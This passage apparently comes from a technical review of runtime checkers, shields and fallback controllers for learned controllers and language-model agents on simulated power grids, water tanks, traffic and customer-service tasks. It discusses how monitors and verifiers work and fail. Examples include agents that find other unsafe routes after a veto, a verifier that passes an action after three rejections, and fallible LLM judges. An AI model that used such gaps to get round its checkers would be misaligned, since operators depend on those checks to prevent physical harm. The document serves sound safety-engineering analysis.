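| Steps in which the fallback took over | Not applicable | 0.78% |

The headline claim is that the AI component reduces area control error by more than 99%. This error measures how far a region is from balancing its own generation, demand and agreed exchanges with its neighbours. But the conventional controller left almost no error to reduce. Its average accumulated error over a 40-second episode was 0.26 MW·s, equivalent to a 1 MW imbalance lasting about a quarter of a second on a grid with 48 generators. The spread of 0.82 is also three times the average, which suggests that a few episodes account for most of the error.

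The error is so small because the simulator rebalances generation and demand at every step, whichever controller is running, which removes most of the problem that frequency control is meant to solve. Shamseldein accepts that the 99% figure could be misleading on its own, and gives little weight to the AI component's lower damping ratio for the same reason.

Two of the reported frequency figures are also hard to reconcile. At the reported maximum rate of change, 0.01 Hz per second, frequency would take about a minute to fall from 60 Hz to 59.407 Hz, which is longer than an episode. Either the episodes started well below 60 Hz or the two figures measure different things. The experiment is good evidence that both checks can run within a control step, but very weak evidence that the AI component controls frequency better than AGC.

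How often the fallback took over depended heavily on the test conditions. Shamseldein had trained the AI component on a grid in which the 14 largest generators had lost most of their inertia, to imitate replacing them with wind turbines. On that grid, the checker replaced 1.6% of proposals in one set of tests. On the unmodified grid, which has more inertia and should be easier to control, it replaced 99.9%. AGC was therefore in control almost all the time on the unmodified grid, so the steady frequency there was due to AGC.

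A further test removed each of the 20 most heavily loaded lines in turn, and the AC power-flow program found a solution for only one of these outages. Shamseldein attributes the 19 failures to the grid model and the solver. A checker that gets no solution can't distinguish a solver failure from a grid with no workable state after the outage, so it has to treat both as unsafe. Applying that rule to all 19 outages would make it reject every proposal, including "do nothing".

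### Adding outages to the check

Neither of Shamseldein's stages includes an N-1 check, which requires a power flow calculation for each line or generator that the grid might lose. If each calculation takes 5 milliseconds, testing all 233 lines would take about 1.2 seconds, and adding the 48 generators would increase the total to 1.4 seconds. Either check would fit into the 4-second cycle that Shamseldein uses as the real-time limit. But storms can bring down two lines together, and testing all 27,028 pairs of lines would take about 135 seconds, or 34 control cycles.

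The 5 milliseconds is an assumption, and measured times vary widely. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares its own program for graphics processors (GPUs) with published timings for ordinary processors. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (Artoisenet and Verstraete, 2026) times a new solver against pandapower, an open-source program.

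| Buses | Program | Hardware | Average time per outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | LightSim2Grid | One core of an i7-13700H | 0.047 ms |
| 1,354 | Hunkemöller and colleagues, faster version | H100 GPU | 0.092 ms |
| 1,354 | Artoisenet and Verstraete | Apple M4 Pro | 1.14 ms |
| 1,354 | pandapower | Apple M4 Pro | 20.5 ms |
| 2,869 | LightSim2Grid | One core of an i7-13700H | 2.35 ms |
| 2,869 | LightSim2Grid | 80 cores | 0.126 ms |
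| 2,869 | Hunkemöller and colleagues, faster version | H100 GPU | 0.155 ms |
| 2,869 | Hunkemöller and colleagues, slower version | H100 GPU | 0.342 ms |
| 9,241 | Artoisenet and Verstraete | Apple M4 Pro | 6.76 ms |
| 9,241 | pandapower | Apple M4 Pro | 97.0 ms |

On the 1,354-bus network, the choice of program and hardware changes the time by a factor of more than 200. For a grid about the size of Shamseldein's, 5 milliseconds per outage looks very cautious. At 0.047 milliseconds per outage, checking all 233 single-line outages takes 11 milliseconds and checking every pair takes 1.3 seconds, so even the pairs would fit into the cycle.

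This advantage runs out on larger grids. The 2,869-bus network has 3,804 single outages to test, which take about 9 seconds on one core and half a second on 80. Testing all 7.2 million pairs of those outages would take the 80 cores 15 minutes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of lines, so faster computers only postpone the problem.

The fast programs also fail to solve some outages. Hunkemöller and colleagues' faster version converges on only about 90% of the outages on the 2,869-bus network, and the slower version on about 99%. The 10% that the faster version misses may not be random. In tests on a 118-bus network, a related version had trouble with outages that moved the grid far from its starting state, which are probably the ones an operator most needs to know about. Hunkemöller and colleagues recommend the faster version for screening, not for a complete N-1 assessment.

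Artoisenet and Verstraete's solver agreed with pandapower to within about 0.01% of nominal voltage, so its speed did not come from stopping early. But the tests excluded outages that split the network into islands, and both programs left out the limits on generators' reactive power, which holds up voltage. A real generator that reaches its limit can no longer support the voltage around it, so a check without these limits may accept an action that leads to low voltage on a heavily loaded grid.

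All of these programs calculate the steady state after an outage, but they do not show whether the grid reaches that state or starts to oscillate on the way. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) includes a test for small oscillations that grow. The test covered 57,122 single and double outages, of which about 10% failed, and took about five hours on a computing cluster. Operators may need such results within 15 minutes.

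### What a slow check costs the tank

If a more detailed check of the tank takes 20 seconds and the checker can run only one check at a time, measurements have to be 20 seconds apart. The water can then rise for 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 seconds between a measurement and the pump taking effect, so the threshold falls from 9.16 m to 10 − 0.02 × 70 = 8.60 m. Once a check takes longer than the interval between measurements, each extra second lowers the threshold by 4 cm instead of 2, because it delays both the current verdict and the next measurement.

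The slow check's extra detail can still be worth the added time. Suppose the check accounts for the rain forecast and the upstream valves, and can prove that the water will rise more slowly than 0.02 m/s. To match the crude 2-second check's threshold of 9.16 m, it has to prove that the water can rise by no more than 0.84 m in 70 seconds, or 0.012 m/s. If it can't, the crude check leaves more of the tank usable.

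*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives a general rule for the timing. If a monitor measures every *ε* seconds and the plant needs *h* seconds' warning, each check must finish within *ε* seconds and look 2*ε* + *h* seconds ahead. The 2*ε* allows one *ε* for the check and one for the wait until the next verdict. With *ε* = 20 and *h* = 30, this gives the same 70 seconds.

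### Looking further ahead

Henzinger and colleagues apply the rule to *neural certificates*, which are barrier functions represented by neural networks. Proving in advance that a certificate is correct for every state can take too long. Verification took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, but had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. Their monitor tests the certificate only on states that the system could reach soon.

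In the example, one satellite approaches another, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds. The monitor uses the known limits on thrust to calculate a cone of states that the satellite could enter. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds where the certificate's boundary lies between that state and the satellite's current position. The network consists of many flat pieces, so the monitor can test one piece at a time with linear inequalities. It starts with a piece on the boundary and works outwards through the neighbouring pieces inside the cone.

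The table compares a small certificate that passed verification with a large, 16-layer certificate that failed it. The large certificate's times come from the runs in which the monitor found a fault.

| Look-ahead | Time per check, small certificate | Time per check, large faulty certificate | Runs in which the monitor found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 2.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 5 of 323 |
| 8 s | 2.9 ms | 5.7 ms | 31 of 323 |
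| 12 s | 3.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 68 of 323 |
| 16 s | 3.8 ms | 10.4 ms | 124 of 323 |
| 20 s | 4.1 ms | 8.9 ms | 181 of 323 |

Looking five times as far ahead took less than twice as long and found the fault in 36 times as many runs. Much of the 100-millisecond interval was still unused, so a 4-second look-ahead would be a poor choice here. The result may not carry over to a grid, because the satellite is a small system with six variables, and the cone grows faster when more things can go wrong. The times are also averages, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may slow down near the certificate's boundary, where there are more pieces to test and the satellite has the least room for delay.

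### Comparing kinds of check

Rules that involve no physics are far quicker to test. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for language-model agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. The monitor tries each command on a copy of the simulated world and tests it against rules about places, the order of events and the content of messages. A check took 5.2 microseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 13.3 microseconds. The quickest checks only looked up a table entry, while others searched a map for the shortest path.

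Those figures exclude the time a language model needs to run, which becomes part of the check if a second language model acts as the judge. A judge that writes a verdict of 100 tokens (word fragments) at 50 tokens per second takes 2 seconds, nearly 400,000 times as long as the average rule check. But it can assess things nobody has written a rule for, such as whether a work order makes sense.

Reachable sets fall somewhere in between. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design for autonomous vehicles that computes reachable sets over short horizons while the vehicle is moving. The program that computes them can adapt its running time to the deadline.

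| Check | Time | Hardware | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on an agent's commands | 0.005 ms | Apple M4 Pro, one thread | Places, order and text, but no physics |
| Single-machine frequency model | Under 1 ms | CPU and GPU | Average frequency for 1 s, no outages |
| Linear flow check | About 2 ms | CPU and GPU | Line flows just after the action, no outages |
| Neural certificate | 2.5–10.4 ms | Not stated | One certificate, 4–20 s ahead, any thrust within limits |
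| AC power flow | 0.05–97 ms per outage | From a single core to an H100 GPU | Steady flows and voltages after that outage |
| Real-time reachability | Set by the deadline | Embedded processors | Every state within a short horizon, under the assumed disturbances |
| Language-model judge | 2 s (assumed) | Not applicable | Whatever the model can read, with no guarantee |

A rule monitor cannot replace a power flow calculation, however fast it runs, so the rows are not a ranking. It makes sense for a checker to run the fast tests first and use the remaining time for the slow ones. Engineers need to know how long the slowest runs take to set the checker's deadline, but most of these measurements give only an average.

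### Fitting more coverage into the same time

Much of the work does not depend on the proposed action, so engineers can do it in advance, which is largely why the new power-flow programs are fast. Standard programs solve the equations by repeatedly replacing them with a linear approximation, whose coefficients form a large matrix called the Jacobian. Hunkemöller and colleagues invert this matrix once, for the intact grid. Losing a line changes only the entries for the two buses at its ends, so they can correct the stored inverse by solving a system of four equations. This correction takes 1–2% of the running time, and most of the rest is spent adjusting for the changed flows and voltages.

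Barrier certificates and shields go further by moving nearly all the work offline. But stored results apply only to the conditions engineers prepared for. If a storm takes out three power lines, the checker needs a new matrix inverse before it can test the next action, at an especially busy time.

Quick screening can reduce the number of cases that need a full check. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) uses linear formulas, similar to the table *H*, to evaluate more than a million power flows per second on networks with several thousand buses. At that speed, screening the 27,028 double outages on Shamseldein's grid would take about 0.03 seconds. If 2% of them came close to a limit, about 540 would need a full power flow at 5 milliseconds each. The whole check would then take about 2.7 seconds instead of 135 and fit into the 4-second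 cycle.

Screening is safe only if it never dismisses a dangerous outage. If the screening error is at most 10 MW, every line within 10 MW of its rating needs the full check. But the error tends to be largest when the grid is under stress, so a bound that engineers measured on ordinary days may fail then.

A trained model can do the screening too. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) studies an AI component that relieves overloaded lines by switching equipment on simulated grids. On a grid with 36 substations, the component has 66,978 possible actions. A neural network predicts how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each action, and the component chooses from the 512 actions with the best predictions. This took 0.92 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 184 milliseconds for a method that simulates the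 candidates one by one, and it earned 94.6% of that method's reward.

The speed-up is less certain than it looks because the average time probably includes many steps with no search. If the slower method had simulated all 66,978 actions at every step, each simulation would have taken under 3 microseconds, but LightSim2Grid needs 47 microseconds for a 118-bus power flow. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller also acts only when a line is close to its limit. If the average does include these steps, both methods would take much longer to make a real decision, which is the time that matters for a deadline.

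The approach also did less well on the largest grid, where it kept the simulation running for 435 steps on average. A specialised program kept it running for 718 but took two and a half times as long per step.

Using a trained model to choose which actions to test is much safer than using it to decide whether an action is safe. A bad ranking makes the AI component miss a good option, but if the model approves an action by itself, an error can overload a line. Running one full power flow on the action finally chosen would prevent most such errors and take only 5 milliseconds.

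Each outage can be tested independently, so separate processors can test them at the same time. Cutting the cluster's five hours to 15 minutes would take about 20 times as many machines, assuming the time falls in proportion. Adding machines doesn't help with a long look-ahead, because a simulation must calculate each second before the next.

Checks can also overlap. Henzinger and colleagues suggest starting each check on a new thread if the previous one is still running. With two processors, the tank's check would still take 20 seconds, but a new one could start every 10 seconds. The water could then rise for 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 seconds, so the threshold would be 8.80 m instead of 8.60 m.

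Some checks can stop early and still give a sound answer. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a program that quickly computes a rough reachable set and improves it for as long as time allows. If the rough set contains every state the plant could reach, the checker can accept an action as soon as the set lies within the limits.

Suppose the tank is at 9.2 m. A rough calculation assumes the fastest possible rise and gives a highest level of 10.04 m, so the checker can't accept further filling yet. A better calculation, which uses the valve's actual position, might give 9.8 m. If time runs out before it finishes, the checker rejects the action.

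An N-1 check, by contrast, can stop early only to reject an action, which it can do as soon as one outage breaks a limit. If it has tested 120 of 233 outages and found no problem, it can't yet accept the action, because any of the other 113 could still break a limit. Testing the most dangerous outages first therefore speeds up rejections but not approvals.

For slow checks, the best option may be to approve a plan instead of a single action. An AI component could submit a schedule for the next half hour a few minutes before it starts, which leaves time for the 135-second check. The approval would expire at the end of the half hour and would depend on conditions, such as no line tripping and demand staying within 2% of the forecast. During each 4-second cycle, the checker would only have to compare measurements with these conditions. If any condition failed, the approval would lapse and the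 AI component would need a new one.

The slow check must then cover everything the conditions allow, including demand 2% above the forecast. Tight conditions are easier to check but lapse more often. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor applies a simple rule of this sort, allowing an aircraft to launch only if it received clearance within a set period.

### When a verdict goes out of date

A verdict applies to the state that the sensors measured, but the plant keeps changing while the check runs. Suppose the 135-second check approves an action that would leave 10 MW of spare capacity on a line. If the flow on that line is rising by 5 MW a minute, it will have risen by about 11 MW when the verdict arrives, and the approved action will overload the line. The verdict was correct for the measured state, but the check should have allowed for the possible rise in flow before the action took effect.

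Approvals can also conflict. The line in the earlier examples is rated at 100 MW and carries 90 MW. Suppose two agents each propose an action that adds 8 MW. Both actions pass if the checker tests them separately against the same measurement, because each brings the flow to only 98 MW, but together they bring it to 106 MW. The checker must either count approved actions as already carried out or cancel all other verdicts whenever an action takes effect.

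Each verdict should name the exact action, the measurement it relies on, the power lines in service when the check was made, and when the verdict expires. Just before the actuators move, a quick test can confirm that the plant is still close enough to the measured state. Each verdict should also work only once. Otherwise, a network fault that delivers an approved command twice could raise a generator's output by 40 MW when the checker had approved 20 MW.

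The age of the measurement can matter far more than the speed of the check. Shamseldein notes that grid control systems typically receive new data every 2 to 4 seconds, while the simulated AI component receives it every 0.1 seconds. On a real grid, a 3-millisecond check could therefore rely on data that is 4 seconds old. In that case, cutting the check to 1 millisecond would shorten the total delay from measurement to completed check by about 0.05%, while receiving data every second would shorten it by nearly three-quarters. Shamseldein leaves tests with delayed data to future work.

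## Simulation experiments with learned controllers and language-model agents

A timing test measures one check at a time. In a *closed-loop* trial, each decision changes the simulated plant, so the AI component, the checker and the fallback controller must respond to the effects of their earlier actions. The most useful trials run the same AI component with and without its checker. They report how often the plant violated a limit, how many actions the checker rejected and how much the checker reduced performance. Few trials report all of this.

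### A shielded controller on a simulated grid

Many power-grid experiments use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes its rules. The simulator advances in five-minute steps and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for three steps in a row. The disconnection can then overload neighbouring lines.

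In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield, a checker that replaces forbidden actions, in simulation. The shield simulates each action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. Malik trained the AI components on a small 14-bus grid and ran them for up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of simulated time. In the layered version, one learned policy sets goals for the grid's layout, and a lower layer carries them out subject to the shield.

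The stress test put one line out of service. These are averages over 20 episodes:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Shielded | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Layered and shielded | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, a large effect even for 20 episodes. Malik describes the 100% loading limit as an invariant that the shield enforces, but the highest loading still averaged 114% in the shielded runs. This is probably because the outage itself overloads a line, and vetoing the AI component's next action doesn't unload it.

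The layered result is much weaker evidence for the shield. An average of 0.25 vetoes per episode over 20 episodes is five vetoes in total, so the layered policy survived at least 15 episodes without the shield intervening. Malik reports no stress-test result for the layered policy without a shield, so the shield's contribution is unknown.

On a larger grid, which the AI components had not seen in training, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps:

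| Controller on the large grid | Highest line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 88% | 0 |
| Shielded | 91% | 18.8 |
| Layered, unshielded | 98% | 0 |
| Layered and shielded | 87% | 12.4 |

Here the shield often interfered with a controller that was working fine. It moved the layered policy further from the limit and the simple policy slightly closer to it. Malik concludes that only the combination of layers and shield is reliable, but the simple policy without a shield did almost as well on this grid.

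The paper, a single-author preprint, is also inconsistent. In one account of what happens after a veto, the shield looks for the safe action closest to the proposal. In another it uses a "conservative fallback action", and in the appendix it does nothing. These are different checkers and should perform differently. The veto threshold is 100% in one passage and 98% in another. The large grid has 59 lines on one page and 118 buses on another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The text still contains a drafting note to replace the charts. The results may be sound, but another team could not repeat the experiment from this description.

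The shield also makes its predictions with the same simulator that determines the outcome. If a real line can carry 8% less than its stated rating on a hot day, an action predicted to load it to 96% of that rating would load it to about 104% of what it can carry. In the simulator, the prediction and the outcome both use the stated rating, so the action counts as safe. Malik accepts that a real grid would need a separate fast model for the look-ahead, and that model would have its own errors.

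### Testing each switching action before use

Hassouna and colleagues, who include a researcher at the grid operator TenneT, ran a larger trial of a similar design. Their simulated grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and each episode lasts a week. The AI component relieves overloads by moving equipment between a substation's two busbars, the conductors that all its equipment connects to. It acts only when a line exceeds 90% of its capacity. A neural network ranks the possible actions, and a checker simulates them in that order and releases the first one that brings every line below 90%. If no action does, the controller does nothing.

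The network learned from a "greedy expert", a program that simulates every possible action and picks the one with the lowest peak loading. It performed 17% better than the expert. Hassouna and colleagues attribute this to training labels that give credit to every good action, whereas older methods credited only the best one. Because both controllers simulate their actions before using them, the 17% measures the benefit of better proposals, not of the check.

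The 90% pass mark can also block helpful actions. If a line is at 120% and the best available action would bring it down to 95%, the checker refuses the action and does nothing, and the line disconnects after three steps. The greedy expert would have taken the action. A fixed pass mark works well while the grid is within its limits, but once the grid exceeds them, a checker needs a second rule that accepts whichever action reduces the violation most.

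In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024), one controller simulates each action together with the loss of each line (an N-1 check) and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If no action is secure, it drops the outage test and chooses greedily. This is sensible because an overloaded grid needs some response, but the N-1 check then lapses when the grid is weakest. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) removes actions that are not structurally N-1 secure from the AI component's list before the component starts.

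The choice of baseline can make a safety method look better than it is. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model improves the examples a grid controller learns from. The monthly voltage violation ratio was between 0.015 and 0.043 when nobody intervened in the grid, and stayed below 0.005 with the learned controller. The reduction is useful, but an ordinary controller with no safety features might have achieved much of it too.

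### Voltage control and the question of who prevented the violation

Voltage control on local power networks is a popular test for safe learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites at least half a dozen studies of it or closely related problems.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) compares two ordinary learning methods with one whose actions are corrected during training whenever the system predicts a voltage violation. The uncorrected methods reduced power losses more than the corrected one, but sometimes broke voltage limits in doing so.

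The paper cautions that its violation figures do not by themselves show that the learned controller is safe, because they describe the actions that reached the network, including those that a human had corrected. The same caveat applies to almost every trial of a checker. Suppose an AI component proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, and the checker corrects 99 of the unsafe ones. The violation rate is 0.1%, but the AI component's own error rate is 10%. An operator needs both numbers, since the second shows how much depends on the checker.

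The paper reports violations separately from average deviation because the average can be small even when a bus is outside its voltage limit. If 99 buses are at their nominal voltage and one is 8% too low, the average deviation is only 0.08%, yet that bus is outside a 5% limit.

Correcting unsafe actions does not always worsen performance. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025), a learning method with a safety layer that corrects unsafe actions reached a lower long-term cost than two methods that only penalised violations. One of those two never fully eliminated small violations. However, the cost appears to include the penalties, which would favour the corrected method because it avoids them. Reporting energy cost and violations separately would make the comparison fairer.

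*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which is not about infrastructure, found that controllers trained with their safety filter on performed better in the end, broke no limits during training and caused less chattering (rapid back-and-forth commands). The risk is that a controller may learn to rely on its filter, as Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks did with their fallback controller. It can then work very well with the filter and badly without it, so a trial should also record how often the filter acts.

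### A water tank judged against a trusted controller

Building managers can save money and carbon by pumping water when electricity is cheap and clean, as long as the tank keeps enough in reserve. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, let a learned controller schedule the pumps but limit its risk relative to a trusted controller. Risk grows with the distance between the water level and its nominal value, and with the power that the pumps draw. After every time slot, the totals so far must satisfy

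*R* ≤ (1 + *λ*) *R*<sub>trusted</sub>,

where *R* is the learned controller's accumulated risk and *R*<sub>trusted</sub> is what the trusted controller would have accumulated. The operator chooses *λ*. A larger value leaves more room for savings and allows more risk.

Yang, Li and colleagues prove that no fixed blend of the two controllers' commands can guarantee that the rule is followed unless it ignores the learned controller completely. Even with 90% of the weight on the trusted controller, an extremely bad command from the learned one can still break the rule. Their algorithm instead works out a set of safe commands for each time slot and restricts the learned controller to that set. In an experiment on a building's water supply, this reduced energy and environmental costs compared with traditional controllers while keeping to the rule.

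A limit on the running total of risk is weaker than a limit on the water level. Suppose the nominal level is 5 m and the risk per hour is the square of the distance from it in metres. A trusted controller that stays 1 m away accumulates 10 units in ten hours, so with *λ* = 0.2 the learned controller may accumulate 12. If it keeps to exactly 5 m for nine hours, the rule alone would let the level fall almost 3.5 m in the tenth, to about 1.5 m. The algorithm would have to hold back some of this allowance to meet the rule in later hours, but a tank that supplies fire hoses would still need a fixed minimum level.

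### Traffic lights in unfamiliar traffic

*RADICS*, a 2021 workshop paper by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, reports both the benefits and the drawbacks of using a checker. The AI component learned to control the traffic lights on a simulated two-by-two grid of junctions, with 500 vehicles an hour arriving on each of eight outer roads. The fallback controller was a fixed timer.

One monitor hands control to the timer when the average speed falls below 4 m/s. A second monitor runs a simulation every 10 seconds to predict the average speed over the next 100 seconds, and hands over control early if it predicts a fall below 4 m/s. The AI component gets control back after at least a minute, once the speed is above 5 m/s and looks likely to stay there.

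Seventeen minutes into the test, arrivals dropped to 100 vehicles an hour on seven of the eight roads for five minutes. Less traffic ought to be easier to manage, but the AI component had never trained on this pattern. The table gives average speeds in metres per second:

| Controller | Familiar traffic | Unfamiliar traffic | Familiar traffic again | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
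| AI component alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI component, first monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| AI component, both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The AI component was 11% faster than the timer in familiar traffic and 42% slower in unfamiliar traffic. With both monitors, it kept the full 11% gain and was only 14% slower in unfamiliar traffic. The remaining slowdown comes from the delay before the timer takes over and the time the timer needs to clear the queues.

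The test is preliminary, and Wheatman and colleagues chose a traffic pattern they knew would defeat the AI component. They also limit the method to systems in which no single decision can cause a total failure. A traffic jam builds up over minutes, so a monitor can wait for the first signs of trouble. On a power grid, opening the wrong breaker can cause damage immediately, so the checker has to act before the command takes effect.

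### A language-model agent that rehearses on a copy

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to repair simulated grids that have overloaded lines, out-of-range voltages or disconnected customers. A planning agent writes a list of actions, and another agent carries them out in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the network. A validator then recalculates the power flow to check whether the plan has removed the violations or caused new ones. If the plan has not improved the state of the network, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the planning agent writes another.

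The system solved every test scenario with four of the six language models, but only 63% and 44% of them with the two smallest. So the validator can't make up for a weak planner, but the only harm from a bad plan in the sandbox is the time it takes to write another.

The networks had at most 69 buses. Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with each other and left a comparison with optimal power flow to later work. The models were allowed to add batteries at buses, and most did so often. An operator who has to clear an overload in the next ten minutes can only use batteries that are already installed, so the success rates may be too optimistic for real operation.

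The order of the actions needs more attention. The published algorithm checks for violations after each action, but only so that it can stop early once the problem is solved. A plan that overloads a line partway through can therefore pass if it ends in a safe state. The intermediate state has no duration in a simulator, but on a real grid it lasts until someone completes the next switching action, so the validator should test every state along the way.

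### What cannot be undone

Rolling back the sandbox is harmless because nothing has happened to the grid itself, but a real grid can't be restored to an earlier state in this way. If a plan cuts power to a pumping station and an operator reverses it ten minutes later, the breaker returns to its earlier position, but the station has missed ten minutes of pumping and its tanks may be nearly empty. Similarly, reversing a command to discharge a battery doesn't restore the lost charge. Some commands are nearly reversible, such as a small increase in a generator's output, provided that nothing has tripped in the meantime. In general, though, undoing a physical action means taking a new action from a new state, and that action needs its own check.

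Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, draws the same line for software agents. A verdict that arrives after a command has gone out can trigger a remedy, but it can't prevent the original effect. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every violation under four conditions:

1. Every action passes through the monitor.
2. No other action takes effect between the check and the release.
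3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rules.
4. A rejection or a failure of the monitor blocks the action.

The second condition is easy to miss when several agents work at once. The fourth condition is enough for most software, but a plant also needs a fallback controller.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from those that took effect. Suppose an agent asks to start a pump without approval and the checker blocks the request. If the checker then treats the rule as permanently broken, it will reject every later request, even after an operator has approved one. If it resets after each rejection, it may lose the record of which approvals are still valid. The checker should base its decision on the actions that took effect and the approvals in force, and keep the failed attempt in the log for auditors.

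### Translating written rules

Operators write many of their procedures in ordinary language, but a checker needs them in a form that a machine can test. Language models seem an obvious way to translate them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider this translation the main bottleneck in verifying what agents do.

In the Planetarium benchmark, models translate task descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for planning problems. GPT-4o's translations were valid code 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, so about 71 of every 100 would pass a syntax check and still be wrong. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

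A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one because it creates false confidence. For example, a plant may require the cooling-water valve to open before the steam valve. If that rule is translated into code as "both valves must be open", the code is valid and the checker will run without an error, but it will let the valves open in the wrong order.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may translate much better. The figures also come from planning problems, not plant procedures. Engineers can write simple limits on flow or level by hand, so the difficulty mainly affects long procedures with many conditions. They can test a translated rule on cases with known answers, such as one record with the valves in the right order and one with the order reversed. That would catch the mistake in the valve example, though not every mistake.

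Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a scale developed for medicine. They gave seven, including the translation result, the lowest grade, "very low", which means that further research would probably produce substantially different figures. They graded the other two "moderate". These grades may be too high, because they started every claim at the top of the scale, whereas observational studies start at "low" under GRADE's guidelines.

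The survey also has gaps. One person did the original screening, and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed and that all three reviewers judged eligible.

### Blocked actions and safe completion

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a checker blocks an unsafe action and leaves the agent with an unfinished task. The study ran 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations about airline bookings and retail orders, using two fairly small language models (9 and 20 billion parameters). In two of the three designs, a verifier reviewed each action and sent rejected ones back for revision. One verifier used general principles, and the other also had the company's written policy.

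The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully, because the agents took other unsafe routes or failed to find a safe one. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed without breaking a rule:

| Model and task | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
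| 20 billion, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 20 billion, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 9 billion, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 9 billion, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

The first column shows that safe completion was just as rare without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any row. These figures do not support the finding Dantas and colleagues list, that "enforcement reduces" safe success. The agents did use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier.

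The 94% figure also needs careful interpretation. In the retail test with the larger model and the written policy, about 72 of 345 conversations succeeded but included a rule violation. The system let the agent's last proposal through by default after three consecutive rejections, but this led to success only once in the whole study. Unless the audit also counted blocked attempts, the verifier must therefore have approved a violation in nearly all of those 72 conversations. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, in a different role, so it may well have had the same weaknesses.

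Letting an action through after three rejections would be unacceptable in a plant, because it breaks the rule that an unresolved check must end in a refusal. It made little difference here because it happened in only 28 conversations. Sah and colleagues also tested a version that ended the conversation instead, and success rates hardly changed.

The results may not carry over to infrastructure, partly because the models were small and partly because the verifier judged whether the agent had followed a procedure. A different way of breaking the procedure could escape such a verifier. A checker that predicts the state of a grid tests the outcome instead, so if it stops an agent from overloading a line by raising one generator, it will also stop the agent from doing so with another. The experiment does raise a valid concern about rules on authority and approval, because those have no physical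 outcome to test.

What the agent receives after a rejection may matter more than the rejection itself. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers a language model as it writes a command so that it produces a permitted alternative. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than those in *The Verifier Tax*, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two papers' results comes from the method. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a safety filter that corrects an action reduces performance less than a checker that can only refuse.

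### Fixed rules and learned judges

AgentSpec, another system in the survey, lets engineers write fixed rules for an agent. When an event triggers a rule, the system blocks the action, logs it or redirects the agent. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents, eliminated hazardous actions by household-style agents and achieved full compliance in driving tests. A score of 100% shows only that the rules covered the hazards tested.

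The alternative is a language model acting as a judge. In one study of robot plans, the best recall was 90%, meaning nine out of ten errors were caught, and the best precision was 100%, meaning no false alarms. These percentages can't be compared directly with AgentSpec's because the tasks differ. Dantas and colleagues also rate the risk of bias as high for the study of judges and moderate for AgentSpec.

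A judge that misses one error in ten is far too unreliable to be the final safety check. If an AI component made 1,000 unsafe proposals a year, 100 would get through. Asking the same judge twice helps little if it makes the same mistake both times, and a model that produces an unsafe plan may also produce arguments for it. Fixed rules give the same result on the same input, so engineers can test them thoroughly, but only a judge can flag a command that no rule forbids.

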